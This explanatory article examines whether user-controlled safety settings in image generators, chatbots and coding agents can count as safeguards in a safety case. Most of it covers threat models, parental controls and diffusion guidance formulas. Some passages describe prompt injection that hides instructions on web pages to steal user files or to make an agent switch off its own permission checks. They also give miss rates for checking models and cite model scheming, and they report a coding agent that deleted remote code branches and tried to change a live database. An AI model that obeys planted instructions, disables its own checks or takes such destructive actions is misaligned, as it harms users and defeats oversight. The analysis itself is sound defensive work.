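# Whether safety settings controlled by the end user can count as safeguards

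## What is a user-held safety setting, and what is a safety case?

A user-held safety setting is a control that the user of an AI system can change and that affects how safe the system's output is. Image generators and language models have many of them, such as content filter sliders and boxes for standing instructions. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Companies sometimes present the same control as a convenience for customers and a safeguard for everyone else. Whether it can be both matters more now that AI developers have begun to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

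For example, Black Forest Labs screens both the requests sent to the hosted service for its image generator, FLUX, and the images it produces. Customers can set the strictness of the screening for each request from 0 (strictest) to 5 (least strict), and the default is 2. The company's help page *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, updated in June 2026, advises customers to try a higher number if the filter flags content that suits their purpose. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a post from four months earlier, lists the hosted service's filters among the company's layers of protection against misuse. The post also cites best practice from the US standards agency NIST and the UK communications regulator Ofcom.

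The company wrote that post for the public, but suppose a firm with the same slider described its filter to a regulator as a safeguard. The slider would show only that a filter exists and that somebody can loosen it. It would not show how many harmful images the filter stops at 2 or at 5, or which customers use each setting, and neither document contains those figures. The figures Black Forest Labs did publish are mostly about protection inside the model, which the slider doesn't change. Using nearly 4,000 test prompts, the outside firm Cinder found that extra training before release had cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models. Cinder's later tests suggested that "industry-standard moderation practices" could remove nearly all of the remaining vulnerabilities, but that doesn't establish what happens when a customer chooses a setting looser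 than the standard.

### The setting and its holder

The holder of a setting is whoever can change it, whether a developer, a business, a parent, an administrator or an end user. The default setting is the value a control has when nobody has changed it. The permitted range is the set of values the holder may choose, and the worst permitted setting is the value in that range at which the system does most harm. For the FLUX slider, the holder is the programmer who sends the request, the default is 2, the range is 0 to 5, and the worst permitted setting is presumably 5, the least strict. The filter may still block some content at 5. Any such blocking is a locked minimum, meaning protection that stays on whatever the user chooses.

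Five kinds of control come up again and again:

- A negative prompt is text describing what an image generator should steer away from.
- Guidance strength is the number that sets how hard an image generator is pushed towards or away from a description. Scenario, an image-generation platform, offers it on one FLUX model with a range of 0 to 10 and a default of 3.5.
- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation with a language model, usually by the developer or by the business that runs the product.
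- A steering coefficient sets the sign and size of a steering vector, a direction that someone adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour.
- A filter threshold is the level of suspected harm at which a separate checking program blocks a request or an answer.

Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes a filter threshold with three values for the company's image generator, Imagen. The default is the medium value, and Google warns that the loosest one might increase objectionable content. Another setting controls whether Imagen may generate people. By default, the Imagen 4 models allow people of all ages and most other versions allow only adults, so a customer who never touches the setting can get a different level of protection after changing models.

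Four parties have a stake in these controls. The developer trains the model, the operator is a business or programmer who builds a product on it, and the end user is the person who uses that product. The fourth is the affected third party, who may never use the system. One example is a person shown in a realistic intimate image made without their explicit consent, who controls none of the settings. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* forbids customers to build the service into systems that make such images.

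Developers, operators and end users can all hold the same control, the system prompt. A developer writes it for its own chatbot, an operator writes it for a shopping assistant that runs on the developer's model, and a hobbyist writes it when sending requests straight to the model. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, the end user controls the system prompt and everything else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. Dividing responsibility this way works only if it is clear which party controls each part.

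An operator could hand its safety setting to end users with a few lines of code, and the developer's description of its filters would stay the same. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [max]* documents FLUX's safety slider, which runs from 0 to 5 and which Cloudflare passes on to programmers who use FLUX through its platform. Hugging Face's *Safety Checker*, a proposed change to a demonstration app on that model-sharing site, adds a "Safety Tolerance" slider and a tick box for the safety checker to the end user's screen. A threat model states who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and what they can change, so it has to identify the last person in the chain who controls the setting.

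### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments use smaller claims to support the conclusion that the system meets those objectives, and the evidence supports the smaller claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

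The example safety case concerns a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Under the case's scope, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The scope also includes assumptions that expire. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and the developer must write a new case once the model's gains exceed that allowance.

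The top claim of a safety case for the image service might be that the service poses no unacceptable risk of producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Three sub-claims could support it: the model rarely produces such images even when asked, the filter catches most of those the model does produce, and staff find and ban customers who get past both. The evidence for the filter would be a test that reports the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer. But the testers must have set the slider to some value, so the result supports the sub-claim only on the unstated assumption that customers use that value or a stricter one.

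In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) want developers to state such assumptions early. A developer first defines the system and the outcomes it must avoid, then justifies its claims about the deployment setting before analysing how the AI might cause harm. One of their examples is the claim that companies with permission to retrain a model will follow the terms of service. "Customers will leave the slider at 2" is a similar claim, and it needs evidence about customers, which no test of the filter can supply.

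A defeater is safety engineers' term for a consideration that would break a step in the argument. If the evidence for a sub-claim comes from setting 2, a customer who picks 5 is a defeater for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters of one worked safety case in a table. One is that two claims rest on the same testing method when they should have had independent evaluations. A safety case can survive an open defeater, but the developer needs to provide more evidence or argument at that step. The developer can also limit the claim to the setting that was tested. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a separate category for claims that hold only under constraints, and a claim about a filter tested only at its default belongs there.

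### From reactors to language models

Safety cases come from industries in which one failure can kill many people. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 then required every nuclear plant to obtain a licence, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case, according to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002). Wilkinson also describes how European law introduced written safety reports for major chemical sites after an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974 and another disaster occurred at Seveso in Italy two years later. The offshore oil industry followed only after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people, and a public inquiry.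 The inquiry's first recommendation was that the company running each installation should submit a safety case for it, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018).

Under these regimes, Wilkinson explains, once the regulator accepts a safety case, it is an offence to run the installation in any other way. ONR's *Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, likewise lists operating rules, the limits and conditions for running a plant, among the things a safety case produces. The person adjusting the controls is normally a worker at the plant, and the safety case determines how far they may adjust them. A customer moving a slider on an image service is under no such rule, and the company itself offers the slider's whole range.

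The method has also failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave had led the official review of the accident, and ONR reprints the review's list of common safety case faults for its inspectors. Some safety cases described an old aircraft as designed and ignored its actual condition. Others set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. Staff at the Nimrod's base did not know that its original safety case existed. A safety case that describes a filter's default setting but not how customers run it would repeat the "as designed" mistake in software.

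AI developers took up safety cases around 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases that year, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. They criticise much of this work because, in their view, AI researchers mostly justify a finished model at release, whereas engineers in other industries build the argument from the first design through to retirement. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions its makers took along the way, and tests are only part of the proof. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in older industries, though most practitioners think they do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats them as an "aspirational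 north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

### Giving a safeguard credit

Credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case attributes to one safeguard. ONR uses a similar expression in nuclear regulation. It lets a plant's ten-yearly safety review "take credit" for smaller reviews in between, and expects the company to have scoped, resourced, conducted and recorded them properly. Feakins and colleagues give an AI example, in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment could cut the rate of scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A safety case that accepted this result would credit the method with removing more than nine tenths of that risk. The rest is residual risk, which somebody has to accept or reduce further.

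Developers usually combine several safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment during research, close monitoring of models in internal use, and protections against misuse after release. The contribution of each safeguard has to be assessed separately, or nobody can tell what would happen if one failed. A filter with a slider has a different effect at each setting, so a single figure for "the filter" depends on an unstated choice of setting.

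People who think first of deliberate misuse say that a control doesn't count if the adversary can switch it off. Clymer and colleagues take this view in what they call control arguments, which assume that some users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. Such a user would set the slider to 5 from the start, so the filter deserves credit only for what it still blocks at that setting. This view is attractive because it doesn't require guessing how customers behave.

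People who think first of accidents reply that most harm comes from users who never wanted it, so a good default prevents much of it. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* presents the company's filters as a way for customers to block unexpected offensive or insensitive images that Imagen can produce. A customer who doesn't want these images has no motive to loosen the filters. Giving the default no credit would ignore the protection these users get and leave a developer with little reason to choose a careful default over a careless one.

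Each side is concerned about a real kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk. It also reports that systematic data remain limited on how common and severe the harm is from AI-generated content in scams, blackmail and intimate imagery. The claim that most harm is accidental is therefore a plausible guess for now.

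The estimate of the filter's overall effect depends heavily on that guess. Let r(s) be the share of harmful images that the filter stops at setting s, and q(s) the share of all would-be harmful images that arise from requests at that setting. The overall share stopped is the sum of q(s) × r(s) over the permitted range. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter stops 90 percent at the default and 40 percent at the loosest setting, and that customers use only those two. If nine in ten of the would-be harmful images arise at the default, the filter stops 85 percent overall. If nine in ten arise at the loosest setting, it stops 45 percent. Because the weights count harmful images rather than customers, the overall share can be close to the lower figure even when 99 percent of customers never touch the slider, if the remaining 1 percent request nearly all of the harmful images.

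The severity of the harm matters as well. If the objective is to keep offensive pictures rare across millions of ordinary requests, the average is close to the right measure, and the default setting provides most of the protection. But if the objective is to keep the yearly chance of mass death tiny, one determined person can defeat it even when the average is high. Non-consensual intimate images are closer to the second case than the small scale of the harm suggests, because anyone who deliberately asks for one has a strong reason to move the slider.

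## Who is the user that a threat model should assume?

A threat model for a user-controlled setting should include more than one kind of user, because someone who dreads violent images and someone who is trying to make them may use the same controls. For each kind, it should cover what they want, whether they are likely to change the setting, and whom the setting protects if they leave it alone. It should also cover whether the person who might cause harm controls the setting. If someone else controls it, the setting can be a real safeguard, even if it would be worthless against a malicious customer who could change it.

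### The ordinary user

Ordinary users don't want harmful output and rarely think about the settings. A filter's default setting can keep them from seeing harmful images they didn't ask for, as long as they don't change it.

Some of the clearest evidence on whether people keep defaults comes from social media. Meta, which owns Instagram, gave teenagers two optional tools: Take a Break, which reminds them to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that internal documents shown at a trial in August 2026 put adoption at 1.8 percent for Take a Break and 8.7 percent for Quiet Mode. Meta had announced in 2021 that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. The low adoption and the high retention both fit the idea that most people leave a setting as they find it, although the teenagers who kept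 the reminders had also chosen them. Fortune (2026) reported that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected in court to the emphasis on low usage, saying that usage had since improved and that Meta later turned the tools on by default for teenagers.

These figures show that few people opt in to an optional protection, but a developer with a strong default needs to know how many opt out. Some of the best public data on this comes from coding agents, whose users often opt out.

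### The user who loosens settings for legitimate work

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or visiting web pages. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Programmers who turn these requests off mostly want to work without interruption, just as a medical illustrator might loosen an image filter that keeps blocking anatomy.

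Any harm that follows is usually an accident, but it can affect people who never chose the setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a remote server. In another, it tried to change a live database.

Users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined interactive use of Claude Code by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic interprets the increase as steadily growing trust, but allows that some users were adjusting the product to their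 taste. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the rise may overstate how much individual users changed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions that control a computer). Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some of these commands in advance.

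The difference from Instagram is probably due to how much each setting inconveniences the user. An ordinary user loses nothing by leaving on a filter that rarely blocks anything, whereas approval requests interrupt a programmer dozens or hundreds of times a day. A safety case for one product therefore can't rely on the share of users who keep the default in another.

Keeping the default may not help much either. Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests, though they rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Most requests were probably harmless, so the 97 percent alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused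 it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second AI model to check the agent's actions, and it blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for Claude Code customers on several plans. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checking model missed 17 percent. Anthropic concedes that the switch is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but the experiment suggests that few people do so for long.

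### The user at risk from themselves

Some people want a protection while they are well that they may not want in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature for adults in this position. The user names someone in advance, and OpenAI can alert that person if the user discusses self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. A human reviews each alert before it is sent, and the alert doesn't include the conversation.

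In this case, the person who controls the setting is also the person it protects. Users can remove their contact at any time, according to FutureFive Australia, so the protection lasts only if they leave the contact in place during a crisis. Someone in distress may never think of the settings page, which leaves the contact in place, but someone who doesn't want to be stopped may remove the contact first. A waiting period before the removal takes effect would help in the second case, but it would also harm users who urgently need to cut off a contact, such as an abusive partner.

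OpenAI's own analysis found that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* puts that at potentially 1.2 million people out of 800 million. A survey could measure how users in general treat a setting to within one percentage point and still reveal almost nothing about how these people treat it.

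Trusted Contact is also optional, and Meta's experience with optional tools suggests that many of the people who need it will not have set it up. A safety case for this group has to rest mainly on protections that need no preparation, such as referrals to helplines, but these also have gaps. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's mode for teenagers after its launch in August 2026. The nonprofit's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made.

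### The malicious user

Malicious users will choose whichever setting helps them, so their victims get only the protection that remains at the worst permitted setting.

Average behaviour reveals little about malicious users, partly because they are rare. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a study with 1,053 participants, the size of Anthropic's experiment, has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. A much larger sample would include some, but too few to change the average much.

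Malicious users can also learn from each other. One person may spend weeks finding a combination of settings that gets past a filter. If they publish it, every reader can use it the same day. A misuse rate measured before publication would then be a poor forecast of later misuse, even though the customer base hadn't changed.

Even if every malicious user loosens the filter, most people who loosen it may have legitimate reasons. Suppose again that one user in 10,000 is malicious and that all of these users loosen the filter, while 5 percent of everyone else does too. Only about one in 500 people at the loose setting would then be malicious. The setting could help the developer decide which accounts to monitor more closely, but it would be a poor reason to ban anyone.

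This matters most where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The threat model for such a safeguard should assume that the novice has already changed every setting available to them.

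### The child whose parent holds the setting

Parental controls restrict the child and leave the settings to the parent. A 15-year-old who wants violent roleplay may be as determined as any malicious adult, but that doesn't help if only a parent can change the setting. Even a sceptic who gives no credit to a control that the adversary can switch off could therefore give some to parental controls, provided that the parent turns them on and the child can't get around them.

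ChatGPT meets these conditions only in part. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent can link their account to a teenager's, then set quiet hours, turn off image generation and receive alerts about serious safety concerns. While the accounts are linked, the teenager can't change the settings that the parent manages. A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default. A parent may be able to turn it off, but other protections for teenagers stay on as a locked minimum.

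However, the teenager can end the link at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings and stops receiving alerts. The main deterrent to unlinking is that the parent will find out. This deterrent may be enough if the parent reads the message and acts on it, but it is much weaker if the parent is absent or is part of the reason for the teenager's distress.

A child can also avoid the linked account. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, warns parents that children can use ChatGPT without logging in, and that the parent's controls don't apply if they are logged out. OpenAI partly addresses this problem for people who have accounts. Its system estimates users' ages and applies protections to those who seem to be under 18, without any action by a parent, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). But when Common Sense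 Media registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days, the accounts never switched to the teenage mode, even after the testers said they were 13.

There seems to be no public figure for how many parents use ChatGPT's controls. OpenAI told European child safety organisations in April 2026 that there had been "good engagement from families", according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), but the notes of the meeting contain no number. Surveys of similar habits give a rough idea:

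- In the United States and Australia, 49 percent of families with smartphone access had parental controls on the device. The figure comes from FOSI (2026), the Family Online Safety Institute, which surveyed 2,003 parents and 2,003 children.
- In the UK, 19 percent of parents had set rules or guidelines for how their child could use AI at home, according to Nominet's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026).
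- More than four in ten children said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety, in a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media (2026).

The share of teenage ChatGPT users with a linked parent is probably well below 49 percent. To link accounts, the parent and teenager must each have one, and one of them must accept the other's invitation, which is more work than turning on controls on a phone. Some parents also don't know that their child uses generative AI. In the FOSI survey, 27 percent of parents said their child had used it in the past week, while 38 percent of children said they had.

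The controls can also fail in families that do use them. Testers from Common Sense Media explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent accounts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the testers received two alerts across 450 prompts. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Some of the prompts may not have called for an alert, so these figures don't give a failure rate. The missing alerts on new accounts are harder to dismiss, because a parent who has just linked an account is likely to believe that the alerts work.

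### The user under attack by someone else

Agents create another case in which the adversary isn't the person who controls the settings. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotel prices, and an attacker might have hidden an instruction on one hotel's page to send the user's private files to a stranger. The attacker normally can't change the user's settings, and the user, as the intended victim, has good reason to keep the protection on.

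Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, to measure how well user-controlled safety settings work. The firm built 72 attack scenarios and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have seriously harmed the user, for example through fraud or the theft of sensitive data. When OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with full access, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded. With a stricter setting called Auto-review, 5.83 percent succeeded, a drop of more than two thirds.

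With three Claude models, by contrast, no attack succeeded in auto mode, and an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded when the permission checks were off. The models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the setting had almost nothing left to prevent. A safety case that attributed the whole result to the setting would overlook the effect of the models' training.

The comparison between the two companies' products is less certain. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. The attackers had also tuned their instructions against an older Claude model. These instructions still worked on an OpenAI model, which supports the worry that attackers can reuse what they learn on one system against another.

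Data on ordinary users are very informative for this kind of attack, because an attacker who plants text on a public page reaches whoever sends an agent there, whatever setting they use. Suppose that a quarter of Codex sessions ran with full access, the share that Anthropic found for Claude Code's bypass mode, and that the attacks were spread evenly over all sessions. At the success rates in this test, about 9 percent of attacks would succeed, and just over half of the successes would come from the sessions with full access. Programmers who turn off the checks to save time therefore also give up protection against strangers.

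### When the wrong person gains access

Parental controls and agent permissions should count as safeguards only while the child or the attacker can't change them. A teenager who uses a parent's signed-in account gains the parent's control over the settings. OpenAI lets parents change some of the controls by asking ChatGPT and then confirming the change, so anyone with access to the parent's open session could probably do the same. OpenAI's help page describes a notice to the parent when the teenager unlinks the accounts, but none when someone changes a setting from the parent's account. Similarly, a controlling partner with access to a victim's phone could remove the victim's trusted contact.

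Once this happens, the threat model has to treat the person like a malicious user and count only the protection that remains at the worst permitted setting. Account security is therefore part of the safeguard. A developer could ask for the password again before anyone loosens a control, or send a notice to a second device. A safety case that relies on parental controls needs evidence that such measures keep children out.

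An attacker who targets an agent may not need a password, because the agent already has the user's access. If the agent can edit its own permission settings, hidden text on a web page could lead it to switch off the control that should have stopped it. Anthropic says the default rules in its auto mode instruct the checking model to block such changes. Anthropic also gives the checking model only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so that web pages and the agent's own explanations cannot lead it to approve a bad action.

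This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checking model missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. The company has since put such transfers in a category that the model should never approve, even at the user's request. Users can still make the transfer by switching to another mode or running the command themselves. The ban is therefore a locked minimum for a hijacked agent that has to stay in auto mode, but not for the user or anyone else with access to the user's keyboard.

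## How do negative prompts and guidance strength suppress unwanted images?

Negative prompts and guidance strength act while an image generator is making a picture, whereas a filter checks the request beforehand or the picture afterwards. Negative prompts and guidance strength are part of the same formula, so a user who changes one can unintentionally weaken the other. Some safety methods add another term to that formula and have the same weakness.

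### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise. At each step the model predicts the noise and the generator subtracts a little of it, and after about 50 steps a clean picture remains. Most of the research below uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that remove noise from a compressed version of the picture and then convert the result to pixels.

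The user's description is an extra input to the model. Developers leave it out for a random share of the training examples, so the model can also predict noise with no description at all. This is the unconditional prediction. The difference between the prompted and unconditional predictions shows which way the description pulls the picture, and a technique called classifier-free guidance exaggerates that pull:

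prediction = unconditional + s × (prompted − unconditional)

Here s is the guidance strength. At s = 1 the generator uses only the prompted prediction. Higher values tie the picture more closely to the description but somewhat reduce image quality. The default is 7.5 in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for a version of the generator with added safety controls. The technique is several years old, but Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck*, still describe it as standard.

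### What a negative prompt changes

Image generators handle the word "without" badly. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of a request for a gentleman from the 1800s without a mustache, which almost always produces a man with one. A negative prompt avoids the problem. The user types "a mustache" in a second box, and the software puts the prediction for that text where the unconditional prediction used to be:

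prediction = negative + s × (prompted − negative)

The model predicts thousands of numbers at each step, and the formula applies to each of them separately. Suppose that for one of these numbers the unconditional prediction is 0.2, the prompted prediction is 0.8 and the prediction for the negative prompt is 0.6. At a strength of 7.5, the result without a negative prompt is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. With the negative prompt it is 0.6 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.1. The size of the change depends on the guidance strength:

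| Guidance strength | Without negative prompt | With negative prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Rearranging the formula shows why the difference disappears in the first row:

prediction = s × prompted − (s − 1) × negative

When the guidance strength s is 1, the negative prompt has zero weight, whatever its text. Below 1, the formula would pull the image towards the unwanted content, but common software doesn't apply the formula at those strengths. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, which adapts the same generator to another software library, turns guidance off and ignores the negative prompt when the strength is 1 or less.

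A user who lowers the guidance strength to get looser, more varied pictures also weakens the negative prompt and can even disable it, but the negative prompt box doesn't show this. A safety case that relies on a negative prompt would therefore have to state the permitted range of both settings.

The negative prompt is also empty by default in both versions of the software, so it protects only people who write one. The low uptake of Instagram's optional tools suggests that many people wouldn't. An operator could fill the box in advance with a list of unwanted content. But if users can edit the box, they might accidentally remove the protection by replacing the list with "blurry, extra fingers" to get better pictures. The operator could instead add its list to whatever the user types. The list should come first, because MindSpore Lab's version cuts off, without warning, the end of a negative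 prompt that is too long.

### The trouble with a constant push

Koulischer and colleagues argue that negative prompts have a deeper flaw. An ordinary prompt pulls hardest when the picture is far from matching it, which is useful. A negative prompt reverses the direction of the pull but keeps this pattern, so it pushes hardest when the picture is unrelated to the unwanted content. It can therefore spoil harmless pictures while changing harmful ones too little.

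At every step, their alternative estimates the probability p that the emerging picture shows the unwanted content, then multiplies the push by p / (1 − p). The multiplier is about 0.01 when p is 1 percent, 1 when p is 50 percent, and 9 when p is 90 percent. In a simple one-dimensional test, this method reproduced the correct distribution, while ordinary negative prompting failed completely. The researchers caution that the failure may be less stark in real images, which have far more dimensions. They also report better results than existing methods at removing a chosen class from two standard sets of small images.

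When users control a safety setting, the damage it does to harmless pictures matters almost as much as the harmful pictures it fails to block. A user whose landscapes come out worse has a reason to clear the negative prompt, even if they never wanted anything objectionable.

### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

Safe Latent Diffusion is an early attempt to make the push more selective. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, left the negative prompt to the user and added a separate safety concept, a text that lists 20 kinds of unwanted content, from hate and nudity to weapons and cruelty. The model itself needs no further training. At each step, the software does the following:

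1. It obtains three predictions from the model: unconditional, prompted, and one for the safety concept.
2. For each number, it subtracts the concept prediction from the prompted one. If the result is at or above a threshold, it makes no new correction to that number. Raising the threshold therefore exposes more of the picture to correction.
3. For the remaining numbers, it multiplies the size of the difference by the safety scale and caps the result at 1. This is the weight of the correction.
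4. It multiplies the weight by the gap between the concept prediction and the unconditional one. It then adds momentum, a share of the running average of earlier corrections, which strengthens a push that keeps going the same way.
5. It subtracts the correction from the pull of the prompt, unless the generator is still in the warm-up, an initial period that lets the overall composition form. Momentum builds up even during the warm-up.

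The full formula is:

prediction = unconditional + s × (prompted − unconditional − correction)

The earlier example shows how selective this is. Suppose the concept prediction is 0.6, the same as the negative prompt's. The prompted prediction exceeds it by 0.2, which is above the threshold in three of the method's four presets. Leaving momentum aside, those presets make no correction and the result stays at 4.7. The most aggressive preset has a threshold of 1.0, so it applies the full correction of 0.4, and the result falls to 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.7, close to the negative prompt's 2.1. Schramowski and colleagues observe that their strongest preset often changes pictures about as much as a negative prompt does.

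The published formula for the weight in step 3 is almost certainly a misprint. According to the text, the method clips the weight, but the formula takes the larger of 1 and the scaled difference, and the paper's pseudocode repeats this. MindSpore Lab's code takes the smaller of the two, which matches the text. If the concept prediction were 0.9 and the safety scale 1,000, the code would give a weight of 1 and a final prediction of −0.55. The printed formula would give a weight of 100 and a prediction of about −520, far outside any useful range. A safety case that relies on this method should therefore refer to a specific version of the code, since a developer who followed the paper exactly would implement a different calculation.

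The warm-up is a compromise, because unwanted content can form before the corrections begin. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) shows that in a run of 50 steps, a famous person's identity can be visible by step 10 in the model's running estimate of the finished picture. The medium preset of Safe Latent Diffusion starts applying its corrections at step 10, so it may have to undo this content, and it uses momentum to do so.

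### What the presets prevented

Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. They searched a public collection of users' prompts with 26 keywords and phrases covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The search returned 4,703 different prompts, and they generated ten images from each. An automatic tool rated only 1.5 percent of the prompts as toxic, so a filter that looked for offensive words would have missed nearly all of them. They then checked the images with two detection programs, one for inappropriate content in general and one for exposed genitals.

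| Protection | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% |
| Weak preset | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium preset | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Strong preset | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Maximum preset | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

The paper's conclusion that negative prompts work less well than Safe Latent Diffusion holds only for the strong and maximum presets. The medium preset, the default in the released software, did no better than a negative prompt at suppressing unwanted images, but it changes pictures less and leaves the negative prompt free for other uses.

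The detectors also flagged harmless images, at a rate roughly equal to the 9 percent recorded for the maximum preset. If this rate was the same throughout and the detectors missed nothing, only the part of each figure above 9 percent reflects inappropriate images. That part fell from 30 points to 10 under the medium preset, a reduction of two thirds rather than half. The maximum preset may have removed almost all inappropriate images, but the detectors flagged too many harmless ones to rule out a small remaining problem.

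A single prompt can also produce a much higher share of inappropriate images than the average, which matters to a parent whose child sees them. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that if a user tried 25 of the prompts without protection, about 96 percent of the images from the worst one would be inappropriate. The strong preset reduced this to 72 percent and the maximum preset to 60 percent, though false alarms inflate these figures too.

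The method is most useful when the user never wanted the content. When the researchers typed a country's name followed by "body", the unprotected model produced nude images about 35 percent of the time on average across 50 countries, and over 75 percent of the time for Japan. They attribute the high rate for Japan to sexualised images of Asian women in the training data. The strong preset cut the average to 9.25 percent and the rate for Japan to 12 percent.

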